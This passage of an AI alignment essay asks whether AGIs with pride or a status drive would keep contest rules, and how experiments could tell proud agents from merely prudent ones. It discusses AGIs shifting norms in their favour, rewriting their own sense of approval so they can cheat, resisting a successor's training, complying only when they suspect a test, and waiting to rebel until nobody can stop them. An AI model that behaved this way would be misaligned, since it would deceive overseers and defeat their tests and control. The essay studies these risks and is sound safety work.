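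An AGI might also keep its pride and still go beyond the limits of the contest. The pessimist worries that an agent with a goal and respect for norms would slowly shift the norms towards the goal. In a contest, it might propose a series of reasonable rule changes that all favoured it. The optimist replies that an AGI proud of its fairness would notice the pattern and object to it. On this view, human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single AGI could look ahead. Byrnes no longer thinks the problem is impossible in principle, but he doesn't know how to balance the two motives.

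The imagined judge can change too. One reader of *6 reasons* reported replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose, and then beginning to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before. This is a single anonymous account, but an AGI able to alter itself could do the same thing more thoroughly. It might then cheat without feeling that it had done wrong. A reader of the essay about Alex and Hugh raised a related concern that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good.

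### Why human institutions seem to enforce themselves

Most human contests don't depend on one contestant's pride to stay fair, because the people around a cheat usually dislike cheating too. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes argues that this is why human institutions seem to enforce themselves. He imagines someone designing a society in which anyone might be a thief or a traitor. A householder with a burglar alarm would have to ask whether the installer was a burglar, and whether the people who recommended the installer were accomplices. Vote counters might take bribes, and people with access to weapons might agree to stop paying taxes. Byrnes thinks checks and balances alone could never hold such a society together.

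He believes real institutions last because roughly 99 percent of people take pride in following norms and in punishing those who break them. When 99 police officers in 100 are honest, they have a decent chance of finding and removing the dishonest one. In support, he points out that a corrupt country doesn't become well governed just because someone gives it a good constitution.

Byrnes expects AGIs to have no such pride unless programmers work out how to build it in. The rules of a contest among them would then have to hold up against every participant, including the enforcers and any coalition that would gain by changing the rules. He says people have never had rules like that.

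Przeworski argues that self-interest is enough to explain why parties obey election results, but his model treats each party as a single player and leaves out the officials who carry out its orders. When Yahya Jammeh lost the Gambian election of 2016, Alieu Momar Njai, the head of the electoral commission, announced the result even though Jammeh had appointed him. Njai later left the country in fear for his safety, and it is hard to see what he gained. If a president expects a coup to fail, it may be partly because he expects many officials and soldiers to act as Njai did. So self-interest may lead presidents to accept defeat only because other people follow norms.

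The 99 percent is a guess, and surveys of cheating suggest it is too high where people gain from cheating. Even the lower of the two main estimates for the athletics championships in Daegu implied that a fifth of the competitors had doped in the past year. Those athletes may still have taken pride in following norms. A sprinter whose training partners all dope may see doping as normal and look down on anyone who reports them.

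Following a norm and enforcing it may also need different motives. A reader of *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) objected that Approval Reward couldn't have started people punishing rule-breakers, because nobody could know that punishment would win approval until somebody had tried it. Byrnes replied that ordinary anger came first. If one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi and their parents have to pick one, the sisters get angry with each other. People learn from many such quarrels that anger shows what someone thinks is bad. Someone can then show that they value honesty by getting angry with a liar.

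If he is right, the AGI he plans, which treats everyone as a friend, might keep to the rules of a contest but feel little urge to act against a rival that broke them. It could still learn from people that honest contestants report cheats, and could report them itself without anger, but the designers couldn't assume that an AGI willing to follow rules would also be willing to enforce them.

### What weaker systems could show

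Experiments with weaker systems could help show whether an agent is proud or only careful. The most useful experiments would vary the chance of getting away with cheating. With the numbers used here, a careful agent, which weighs only the consequences, should start to cheat when its chance of success passes about 57 percent. A proud agent, which places no value on unearned rank, should not cheat whether the chance is 10 percent or 90. An agent with a strong enough sense of shame should not cheat either, but researchers could tell it from the proud agent by raising the prize, since a large enough prize should lead it to cheat and make no difference to the proud agent.

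If an agent reported a flaw in its own winning entry despite having good reason to think nobody would find it, that would be evidence that a capable agent would stay inside the contest. The evidence would be stronger if the agent made the report privately, where it could not win admiration for its honesty. Cheating that became more common as models improved under the same rules would suggest that a capable agent would leave, as would a champion's attempt to delay the training of its successor.

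In response to the attack on Hugging Face, Thornley suggests that OpenAI could offer such agents the score they want without their having to earn it, and see whether they still attack. Researchers could similarly offer an agent with a status drive a title it hadn't won. If it accepted, they would learn that it valued unearned rank, which is a bad sign for how it will behave when it becomes more powerful. They would also have found an easy way to satisfy it in the meantime.

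Good conduct under supervision is much weaker evidence that an agent values the rules than good conduct when it thinks nobody is watching. A proud agent, which wants to win fairly, and a prudent one, which wants to avoid being caught, will both comply when cheating is likely to fail, so a thousand clean contests may not show which of them the overseers have. Suppose that when nobody seems to be watching, the proud agent complies 95 percent of the time and the prudent one 30 percent. The proud agent is then about 100 times as likely to produce four clean contests in a row. But if the prudent agent suspects a test and complies 90 percent of the time, the proud agent is only about 1.2 times as likely to produce the same record.

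Even if tests were perfectly hidden, a weak system still couldn't do everything a strong one could. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours, provided they lead to safe behaviour whenever it actually has a chance to go rogue. A system too weak to take over never has the most important of those chances. Researchers can make it believe it does, but a more capable system would be harder to fool.

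Training an agent to be cautious makes a clean record even less informative. Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI afraid of getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan. A reader of Forethought's proposal worried that risk-averse AIs would give no early warning, because they would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply on Forethought's newsletter was that people could pay an AI for convincing evidence that it or another AI was misaligned, and so get the warning without the damage. An AGI with a status drive might gladly expose a rival on those terms, but it would expose itself only if it valued the payment more than the rank it expected to gain by waiting.
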